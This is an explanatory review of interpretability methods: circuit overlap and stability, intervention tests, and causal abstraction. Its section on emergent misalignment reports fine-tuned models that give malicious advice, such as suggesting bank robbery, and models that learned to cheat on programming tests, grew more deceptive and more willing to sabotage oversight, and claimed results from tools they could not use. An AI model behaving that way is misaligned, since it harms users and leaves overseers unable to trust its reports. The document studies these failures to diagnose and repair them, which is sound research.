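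The two papers are compatible because they changed different things and examined the models at different levels of detail. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept their arrangement, so the same cue always identified the answer. Franco and colleagues changed the order of the names, which can make a different cue useful. They also compared both the connections between components and what those connections carried, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues compared only the connections and explicitly left the rest open.

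Whether the two GPT-2 families share a mechanism therefore depends on which part of the computation is considered. Ablating the copying head should affect both families, whereas removing the mark for the second item should affect only the prompts in which the right name comes second. If GPT-2 Small made errors in both families because the head copied names badly, one repair could fix them all, but if the mark was missing, the same repair would help only one family.

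### Why one computation can have many circuits

Redundant paths are one reason methods find different circuits for the same computation. Suppose a model has two paths, P and Q, and either is enough to produce the answer. Removing P changes the output very little while Q remains, so a greedy program such as ACDC, which decides on one edge at a time, discards P and then has to keep Q. On another set of prompts, removing P might change the output by slightly more than the program's threshold, so it would keep P and discard Q, giving a circuit with different edges for the same model.

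Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs of such close decisions. When they ranked the edges with a separate attribution method, most of the edges specific to one condition fell below the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while the edges common to all conditions ranked well above it. Their results show that extraction is noisy and that several circuits can be valid for one task. They don't treat this as proof that the model itself has several independent routes, since testing that would require ablating more than one circuit.

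Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one subgraph of GPT-2 that performs IOI, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, about 4% of the 2,351 distinct edges. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, even with all other edges set to zero.

Chen and colleagues distinguish this from the backup heads that other researchers found in GPT-2. Backup heads are largely inactive until someone ablates the heads that normally copy the name, and then the backup heads take over. A graph of the intact model may therefore leave out a backup head that a method based on ablation might include. Chen and colleagues argue that their subgraphs coexist in the normal model and each support the task.

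Their figures suggest that a flexible search may be able to assemble a solution that the full model doesn't use. Removing the first subgraph's edges from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names. More than 90% of the second subgraph's edges were still in place, but they were not enough for the full model to perform the task. They also found a subgraph of just three edges that performs the task, whereas even the simplified version of the known IOI circuit has five.

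In a very small network, researchers can list every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to tell whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Most of these could be read as several sequences of logical operations. Interchange interventions didn't identify a single algorithm either, because two different algorithms both matched the network's activity perfectly.

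The number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several functions at once. A language model is far larger and has far more to learn, so the toy result doesn't show how many explanations a language model's behaviour would have. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. For someone who wants to repair a failure, an explanation may be enough if it correctly predicts what an intervention will do.

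### Choices made by the analyst

Pruning the same attribution graph with different thresholds can produce different results. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the graphs of short factual prompts with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. In Gemma 2 2B, two pruned versions of the same graph overlapped by only 0.33 on average. Parekh chose combinations that would remove different parts of the graph, so ordinary threshold changes may have less effect. He recommends keeping the edges that survive every combination and treating those that survive fewer than half as noise.

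This procedure can't correct for the choice of features, because all nine versions use the same feature dictionary, the trained set of features. A different dictionary may split a concept into different features, so two graphs of the same output may share few node names. Franco and colleagues cite the instability of sparse autoencoder features as a known drawback and derive their signals partly from the model's own weights. Kenney's comparison of cross-layer and single-layer transcoders showed that the choice of dictionary can even change which pattern of connections is most prominent.

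The choice of examples also matters when a circuit represents a whole task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this by bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with some examples repeated and others left out, and extracted a circuit from each. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it reaches at least 0.8 in this test.

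Changing the settings had a larger effect in some cases. For the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, two configurations gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size, which limits it to 10 / 28 = 0.36.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard warn that unstable results don't prove that several circuits are equally valid. Some of the variation may come from small samples or approximate scores, which better methods could reduce. But approximation doesn't explain all of it, because even when they calculated the effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small exactly, the effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size.

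### A yardstick for differences between failures

Dissimilar graphs are therefore only weak evidence against a shared mechanism. Suppose, using the invented numbers from earlier, that one in five pairs of failures shares a mechanism. If half of those pairs and 95% of the others have dissimilar graphs, then finding dissimilar graphs lowers the probability of a shared mechanism only from 0.20 to 0.12.

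An overlap score also means little until one knows how much two graphs of the same thing overlap:

| What changes between extractions | Average edge overlap |
|---|---|
| Resampled examples, three models and three tasks (Méloux and colleagues) | 0.56 |
| New prompts from the same frequency band, Pythia-1.4B (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | 0.39 |
| Pruning thresholds for one graph, Gemma 2 2B (Parekh) | 0.33 |

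An overlap of 0.35 between two failures could thus be as high as repeated extraction would allow, or far below it. One simple way to correct for this is to rescale the score so that 0 stands for unrelated graphs and 1 for repeated extractions of the same graph:

rescaled overlap = (overlap between cases − overlap of unrelated graphs) / (overlap of repeated extractions − overlap of unrelated graphs).

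In the control with two rules, the circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, while random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by 0.141. The rescaled value is (0.211 − 0.141) / (0.789 − 0.141) = 0.11. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits contain about 2.8% of the edges, so random ones would overlap by about 0.014. The rescaled value for different frequency bands is (0.366 − 0.014) / (0.385 − 0.014) = 0.95. Both raw scores look low, but only the circuits for the two rules differ by much more than repeated extractions do. For real failures, the baseline should again be graphs of unrelated outputs rather than random edges.

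Measuring the spread is harder for a single failure than for a task, because there is no dataset to resample and the same tool with the same settings will usually return the same graph. An analyst can instead vary the thresholds, use a second feature dictionary, or reword the prompt in ways that preserve the error. Rewording may lead the model to use a different mechanism, as changing the order of the names apparently did in GPT-2 Small. The analyst should therefore keep variation from rewording separate from variation caused by thresholds and dictionaries, which can't change what the model did.

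## One intervention that changes several failures

Researchers can also look for a common cause more directly, by changing something inside the model and checking whether several failures change together. They have done this for invented answers to questions about people, where attribution graphs suggested what to change. They have also done it, without attribution graphs to suggest the change, for the broad misbehaviour of some models after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

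### Three reasons why one repair might work

Suppose that changing one part of a model corrects two different failures. There are three possible explanations:

1. Common cause: the same fault produced both failures, and the intervention removes it.
2. Common late stage: different faults produced them, but both faults reach the output through the same later part, and the intervention blocks them there.
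3. Override: the part had little to do with either failure, but changing it strongly enough determines the output anyway.

Four kinds of result help to tell these apart. The first is whether both amplifying and ablating a part end the failure. Amplifying a part shows only that it can influence the output. For example, Zhao and colleagues corrected an arithmetic step by amplifying a multiplication feature. If removing a part's normal contribution also ends the failure, the failure probably depended on that part, although the replacement value and any backup parts affect the result.

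The second question is whether a random direction of equal size works too. If it does, the intervention is probably just disrupting the model. Even if it doesn't, the intervention may be overriding the failures without acting on their cause. For example, a direction for refusing to answer will produce more refusals than a random one, whatever caused the wrong answer.

A change at layer 20 can't affect what the model has already computed at layer 10 for the same token, so researchers have to examine or change the earlier layers separately. If two failures depend on the same faulty earlier part, they have a common cause, but if each depends on a different one, they share only a late stage.

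The fourth is the effect on outputs that were already fine. An override strong enough to stop invented answers may also make the model refuse questions it can answer. But side effects don't rule out a common cause, because the faulty part may have other uses.

### Questions about people the model does not know

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses Anthropic's feature graphs to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts and sometimes admits that it doesn't know. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", although Batkin is fictitious. When a user asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

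In the graph, the apology traces back to a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that are active in any chat between a user and the assistant, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthen the "can't answer" features. Other features pushed the model to name a sport but were outweighed.

For comparison, the researchers asked the model about Michael Jordan. The "can't answer" features were weak or inactive on this prompt, so they traced the inputs to these features instead of those to the answer "Basketball". They found that "known entity" and "known answer" features, which respond to people and topics familiar to the model, were suppressing the "can't answer" features.

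If this account is right, strengthening the "known" features should make the model invent an answer, and weakening them should make it decline. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on four chat prompts:

| Question | Normal answer | Change to the "known" features | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activated | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Inhibited | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
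| A paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers | Declines | Activated | An invented answer |
| A paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy | A well-known paper that he did not write | Strongly inhibited | Declines |

They made these changes in Claude itself, not in the replacement model, and chose the feature groups before measuring the effects. The changed answers are the most informative part of the test. Some of the agreement between the graph and the effects on other features is automatic, because the technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which prevents indirect effects before that layer.

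The model invented an answer without intervention on only one of the four prompts, the one about Karpathy. The "known" features were active there, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model may have recognised Karpathy's name without knowing any of his papers, and then guessed a famous paper from his field. For Batkin and Batson, the researchers turned a correct refusal into an invented answer. This shows that the features can cause such answers, but not that they usually do. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many of the answers a model invents without intervention could be fixed this way. They describe their examples as successes, and say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

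An override is also still possible, because the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Inhibiting a feature in this study means setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which goes further than ablation. One prediction also failed, since activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

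The two answers the model invented without intervention, about Batkin's sport and Karpathy's paper, show how failures could share a late stage but have different causes. The Batkin prompt is bare text rather than a chat, so presumably little activates the "can't answer" features. In the Karpathy chat, those features are on by default, but the "known" features suppress them. Activating the "can't answer" features might turn both answers into refusals, but inhibiting the "known" features should help only with Karpathy. The researchers did not try either change on the bare text.

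*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made a model refuse questions about entities it recognised and invent facts about entities it didn't. It also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. This suggests that recognition affects the retrieval of facts and not just the final decision to refuse.

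The evidence therefore supports the account for several kinds of named entity, but the account may not apply to invented answers in general. For example, a false date in a summary may have nothing to do with recognising a name.

### One direction in several misaligned models

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Other researchers got the same effect with bad advice. For instance, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Here each failure is a whole fine-tuned model, and the question is whether different bad data made the models misbehave in the same way.

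The evidence is about directions in the models' activations and, in one study, attention heads. None of it is about attribution graphs, so it can show that one intervention affects several failures, but not whether similar graphs would have predicted this.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, took the average activation over a model's misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. If v is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and h is an activation vector, then

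ablation: h′ = h − (h · v) v

amplification: h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4) and amplification with α = 2 gives (5, 4).

Amplifying this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned, according to the summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the size of the effect as a fall in the share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. The directions from models with different training data also had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

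Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for features instead of an average difference. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and on insecure code. Then they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features became more active on 44 test questions. They amplified each of 1,000 candidates in the original model and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

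The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering in the opposite direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In both cases, the researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The increase in this feature's activity also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) similarly tests steering in both directions on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

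### Misbehaviour that the shared direction does not explain

Wang and colleagues tested these models for several kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models trained on different data showed different mixes of them. No single feature reproduced any model's mix. Amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while amplifying a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors.

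Some misaligned answers seem to have a different cause. After fine-tuning on human-written code and answers, GPT-4o gave some misaligned responses, but they appeared alongside incoherence and were almost as common when the training data was harmless. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a separate effect, so two models can both count as misaligned for different reasons.

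Conversely, models that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test but were more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. In GPT-4o, learning to cheat also made the toxic persona feature more active. One form of deception was claiming results from tools the model couldn't use. Amplifying a feature for lying in the original model made such claims more likely, but amplifying the toxic persona feature did not.

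Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea of a general misalignment direction. They compared directions from models whose training data differed in format as well as subject:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
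| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The Olmo model with bad medical training gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before ablation. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The same intervention therefore did not work for both models, even though both showed emergent misalignment.

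The size of the increase is puzzling. The cosine between these two directions was never further from zero than −0.10, so ablating the code direction removes at most 0.10², or 1%, of the squared length of the medical direction. The ablation must have raised the rate by changing something else. Li and colleagues compared only the two directions and the unaltered model, so it is unclear whether removing a random direction would also have raised the rate.

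They also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves more on questions that resemble its training data. They measured the distance between each question and the training data in the original model's activations, and its rank correlation with misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment spreads broadly but is usually strongest when the test task matches the training task. Advice datasets may therefore produce similar directions partly because they have a similar format.

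### Where the faults enter

Nadaf tested the common direction more thoroughly, in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. The answers were identical, so their content could not explain the difference in activations. He repeated this in four domains, including code, and found that the resulting sets of directions overlapped far more than random ones. He did this before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning could not have produced the directions.

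| Intervention | Effect on misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions from activations throughout fine-tuning | From 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove them from activations only after fine-tuning | Reduced by 36% | Increased by 1.6% |
| Add them to the original model | From 0.0% to as much as 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Keep weight updates from using them during fine-tuning | 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction | |

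These results count against an override, because both addition and removal had an effect. But the random controls for removal are weak. Activations in this model have 5,120 dimensions, so four random directions would account for only about 4/5120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length on average, and removing them would do very little to any model. A fairer control would remove directions that account for as much of the activation as the real ones, and Nadaf acknowledges that he did not run it.

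The last row of the table suggests that the misbehaviour passes through the directions but does not originate in them. When fine-tuning was prevented from changing the weights along them, it still produced as much misalignment as before. Soligo and colleagues' results also suggest this. According to Nadaf, removing their direction from the fine-tuning weight changes lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%, although ablating the direction from the activations had almost eliminated misalignment. Changes elsewhere in the weights may activate the direction, and these changes could differ between a model trained on medical advice and one trained on financial advice.

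The removal after fine-tuning also left almost two thirds of the misalignment in place. Nadaf's data can't show whether the rest arises through other pathways or the intervention was too weak.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts that write to such a direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction at layer 23. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

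This is far more overlap than chance would produce. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads. Three random sets of five of those heads would share about 0.01 heads on average (5³/96²). A better baseline would be a harmless fine-tune traced in the same way, since some heads may respond to almost any fine-tuning.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. They compared this with ten random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer:

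| Training data | Misaligned answers, unaltered model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine prompts and the advantage over random heads was much smaller for the medical model. The researchers also tested whether the three shared heads do the same job in each model. They copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how strongly the second model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one:

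recovery = (score with the other model's heads − score with the original model's heads) / (score with its own heads − score with the original model's heads).

The financial model's average score was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with heads from the original model and −0.037 with heads from the medical model. Compared with the original model's heads, the medical model's heads raised the score by 0.070 and the financial model's own heads raised it by 0.120, a ratio of 0.58. Averaged prompt by prompt, the ratio was 0.59. Across all six combinations it ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, so the heads were at least partly interchangeable.

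Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that the same components play the same role in different failures, but it doesn't show that the failures have a common cause. A head's output depends on its input, so the heads may only pass on differences that arose earlier in the model. Haseeb and Tahir note that their method does not isolate the weight changes responsible. The three models also started from the same original model, so similar behaviour is likely to use the same heads.

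The studies ran different parts of the four tests:

| | Weakening and strengthening | Comparison with other interventions | Earlier parts | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Both | No random directions reported | Traced the inputs to the features | None reported for unrelated abilities |
| Wang and colleagues | Both | 1,000 candidate features | Left the circuit to future work | Limited incoherence |
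| Nadaf | Both | Random directions | Restricted the weight updates | Coherence improved, but the narrow behaviour disappeared |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Removed heads, amplified the direction | Ten random sets of heads | Did not separate earlier differences | No loss of coherence; at most one answer changed on 30 maths questions |

The narrow behaviour that disappeared in Nadaf's experiment was giving the kind of bad advice found in the training data. The intervention may have prevented the model from learning to play a reckless adviser at all. If so, the loss is part of the repair, not a side effect. Nadaf did not run the measurement that would settle this. Haseeb and Tahir also replaced the medical model's top five heads in a model with harmless medical training, and that model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers barely changed. Neither this result nor the short maths test shows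 that other abilities are unaffected.

Retraining gives a clearer example of a repair that works without removing the original fault. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. About 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score, which was based on answers to general questions, to 0.1%. The same amount of training on health advice, though unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, the behaviour that had caused the misalignment, than the one retrained on secure code.

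## How to test a claimed common mechanism

When one intervention repairs several failures, they may share a cause or a late stage, or the intervention may override them. To tell these possibilities apart, an analyst has to decide in advance which results would count against a common mechanism. The comma and sorting examples from the beginning can illustrate such a test.

In an invented example, a small model fails on two tasks. In task A, it is told to write travel plans without commas but uses them anyway. In task B, it is told to write programs that return numbers in ascending order, but the programs leave them unsorted. The attribution graphs for both tasks show little influence from the instruction, so an analyst labels all the failures "underweight relevant tokens" and suspects a common mechanism.

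### Naming the parts and their job

A testable claim specifies which parts of the model are involved and what they do. For example, the analyst might claim that eight attention heads in layers 12 to 16 copy the content of an instruction to the position where the model writes its answer, and that they copy too little of it in both tasks. The claim would be wrong if the heads did something else, or if they copied the sorting rule properly and a later layer failed to use it.

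The analyst also decides in advance what counts as a repair. In task A, the contrast is between the comma and " and". In task B, it is between "numbers" and "sorted" after "return". A repaired plan must also contain no commas, and a repaired program must pass its tests.

### Measuring the resemblance

Suppose the graphs for failures on task A and task B overlap by 0.45 on average. If they overlap with graphs of unrelated failures, such as wrong sums, by 0.30, and repeated extractions of the same graph overlap by 0.50, then the overlap between the two tasks is three quarters of the way from the level for unrelated failures to the level for identical ones. But if graphs of matched successes on the two tasks also overlap by 0.45, the resemblance is not specific to the failures.

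Comparing failures with successes can also reveal different kinds of failure on the same task. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits ("44 + 22") and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words and 6.8% with Italian words. For each model, the researchers found the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for sums in digits, then measured how strongly the model relied on them for each sum in words.

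A model almost never got the answer right when it hardly used these neurons, and was more likely to be right when it used them heavily, though it still often failed. So in some failures the model doesn't use its usual arithmetic neurons, and in others it uses them but goes wrong for another reason. Patching the neurons' activations confirmed that their involvement predicts success. However, the model's uncertainty about its answer predicted success about as well in English and much better in Spanish. De Varda and colleagues caution that two formats can use the same neurons without performing the same computation.

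### Choosing the heads on task A and testing them on task B

The analyst chooses the eight heads using only failures in task A, picking those that best prevent the comma when restored from matched successes. The analyst then keeps the same heads for task B, because choosing again there would probably turn up some heads that work whether or not the tasks have anything in common.

The analyst next collects 100 failures from task B and matches each with a similar programming prompt on which the model does sort the numbers. The analyst then reruns the model on each failure, replacing the outputs of the eight heads with their outputs on the matched prompt. The analyst repeats this with eight random heads from the same layers, and with eight heads chosen the same way on an unrelated task, such as naming capital cities.

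Suppose the heads from task A repair 62 failures, the random heads 9 and the heads from the capital-city task 58. This shows that replacing just any eight heads isn't enough. But it doesn't support a specific mechanism, because the heads that matter for naming capitals work almost as well. If the capital-city heads instead repair only 12 failures, the result supports a mechanism specific to tasks A and B, although that mechanism could still be a common late stage.

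An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two repair rates p and q, each measured on n failures, is

p − q ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

| Heads compared with those from task A (62 repairs) | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads, 9 repairs | 53 | 42 to 64 |
| Heads from the capital-city task, 58 repairs | 4 | −10 to 18 |
| Heads from the capital-city task, 12 repairs | 50 | 39 to 61 |

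This formula assumes separate samples, but the analyst tests every set of heads on the same 100 failures. It is therefore better to count the failures that only one of the two sets repairs. If b failures respond only to the heads from task A and c only to the others, the interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Totals of 62 and 58 repairs can come from different values of b and c. If b and c are 12 and 8, the interval is −5 to 13 points. If they are 42 and 38, the interval is −14 to 22. In the second case, the two sets repair mostly different failures, and task B probably contains failures of more than one kind.

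Both formulas also hold only if the failures are independent. If the 100 prompts come from ten templates, and failures from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, so the 100 failures are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. The interval for 62 against 12 then widens to between 23 and 77 points, which still excludes zero.

In a real study with a similar design, Li and colleagues selected attention heads on strings of symbols and ablated them on questions about written reports. They too kept the heads fixed, because selecting again would have tested a different claim. In a larger version with three models, ablating the fixed heads lowered accuracy on the reports by 4.9 to 8.6 points, though the researchers give no confidence intervals. Strong transfer was rare even between prompts that differed only in their answer words. The fixed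 heads met the thresholds for both removing and restoring the effect in only 6% of the 1,024 combinations of 256 answer-word pairs and four symbol orders.

### What four explanations predict

The repair counts are only part of the test, because different explanations can predict the same counts.

| Measurement | Shared mechanism | General-purpose machinery | Shared answer stage | Separate mechanisms |
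|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of A and B, compared with unrelated failures | Higher | About the same | Higher, mainly in late layers | About the same |
| Failures in B repaired by heads from A | Many | Many | Many | Few |
| Failures in B repaired by random heads | Few | Few | Few | Few |
| Failures in B repaired by heads from an unrelated task | Few | Many | Many if its answers have the same form, otherwise few | Few |
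| Tasks harmed by ablating the heads from A | Tasks with an instruction to carry forward | Nearly all | Tasks with the same form of answer | Mainly A |
| Parts that affect only A or only B | Mainly parts that read the prompt or write the answer | The faulty parts | The faulty parts, in earlier layers | Most parts |
| Copying the heads' outputs between A and B | Transfers the rule | No specific change | Transfers a choice of word but no rule | No specific change |

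The specificity gap measures harm to other tasks. Capital cities are a poor control for a shared answer stage, because the answers have a different form. In both A and B, the model writes a common continuation where a less common one would be right, so the eight heads might simply favour common continuations. A better control would be a task with no instruction to follow in which the model makes the same kind of mistake.

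To look for parts that affect only one task, the analyst restores other heads on both sets of failures. Suppose some heads in layer 5 repair the commas but not the sorting, and some in layer 9 repair the sorting but not the commas. Then the faults probably arise separately and share a late stage, the eight heads in layers 12 to 16. Finding only the heads in layer 5 would be weaker evidence, because the sorting failures might just be harder to repair. Li and Subramani similarly ablated the parts exclusive to each of two circuits, but they measured the harm to correct answers rather than the repair of failures.

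The last row of the table tests whether the heads do what the claim says they do. The analyst copies their outputs from a programming prompt that asks for ascending order into a travel prompt that asks for a list of train fares in any order. If the heads carry the content of the instruction, the fares should come out in ascending order, and outputs from a prompt that asks for descending order should reverse them. General disruption would be unlikely to cause either result. If the fares stay unsorted but the model stops using commas, the heads may carry a general signal to follow instructions, and the analyst would have to revise the claim.

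### Causal abstraction

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's internal activity on one prompt with the corresponding activity from another. Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, specifies what this swap should do if a hypothesis about the mechanism is correct. The analyst writes the hypothesis as a small program and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. For example, the program might read a rule from the prompt, store it in a variable, and choose a next word that obeys it. The analyst then runs the program and the network on one prompt, replaces the program's stored rule with the rule from a second prompt, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they agree.

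A variable may be spread over many neurons, or occupy only part of what a head writes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe distributed alignment search, which learns where to look. It re-expresses an activation vector h in new coordinates with an invertible matrix W, swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and converts the result back:

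h(patched) = W⁻¹ · [(I − D) · W · h(target) + D · W · h(source)].

D is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the coordinates to swap. For example, let W turn (x, y) into (x + y, x − y). A target of (3, 1) becomes (4, 2) and a source of (5, 5) becomes (10, 0). Replacing the target's first coordinate with the source's gives (10, 2), which converts back to (6, 4). Training adjusts W until the network's outputs after such swaps match those of the program, while the network's weights stay fixed.

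In these terms, the claim is that the same W and D work for both tasks A and B. The analyst should therefore train W on task A and measure the accuracy on task B without further training, because two separately trained matrices could both succeed even if the variables had nothing in common.

An overly flexible transformation is a problem even on one task. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear transformation can align any program with a network. We would then learn little about the network from a high accuracy. Restricting the search to linear maps and testing on a new task makes such an uninformative match less likely, though linear maps can also be misleading.

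### Unnatural activations and dormant paths

Any swap combines values from two different runs, and the model may never produce that combination itself. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a circle. If the circle has radius 1, taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also tested three common methods, including distributed alignment search, in real models, and all three produced activations further from the natural ones than the natural ones typically are from each other.

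An unusual activation isn't always harmful. If the next layer reads only the first coordinate, an unusual value in the second has no effect on that layer. But the activation can cause problems if it reaches a path that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues attribute an important case of this to Makelov and colleagues (2023), who showed that patching a subspace, meaning only some directions of an activation, can activate a dormant path.

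For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 2 when the model follows the rule and 0 when it ignores it, but no later layer uses this number. The second can change the output, but it is 0 on every prompt. An analyst takes the component of (2, 0) along the diagonal between the two axes, which is (1, 1), and patches it into (0, 0). The second number becomes 1 and the output changes, so the diagonal appears to carry the rule, although the model never uses it for that. Copying the whole activation would give (2, 0) and leave the output unchanged, which exposes the mistake. It is therefore a warning sign if patching part of an activation changes the output but patching all of it does not.

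Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a penalty when they train the alignment, which keeps the patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. They present it as a first step. For the eight heads, the analyst can also choose successes that match the failures as closely as possible and check whether the patched activations fall within the natural range.

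### Zero, average or another prompt

Ablation requires a replacement value, and the choice of value can change the conclusion. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, which originally recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They varied the replacement value, whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, and whether they ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%.

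Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the measured recovery. Suppose the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4 / 4.5 = 89%, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives (75 + 200) / 2 = 137.5%.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement value for a connection partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer that computes what share of the symbols so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the symbols' positions, which are the same for every input of the same length. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, which makes the connection appear essential. It appears irrelevant if its value is instead replaced with the one from another input of the same length, since the two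 values are identical.

The same problem would affect task B, where every prompt specifies ascending order. The average output of the eight heads over these prompts contains the sorting rule, so replacing their outputs with this average would not remove it. The average has to cover prompts with different instructions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives a similar example from code, where patching between two prompts that use the same variable name misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

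Replacing a component's output with zero also has a drawback, since zero may be far from any normal value. In experiments on string operations, Mondorf and colleagues found that ablation with zeros and with averages gave similar results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead proposes using the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least. On IOI, the disturbance from this constant for the median component was 11.1% of that from zeros, 33.0% of that from averages and 17.7% of that from random prompts.

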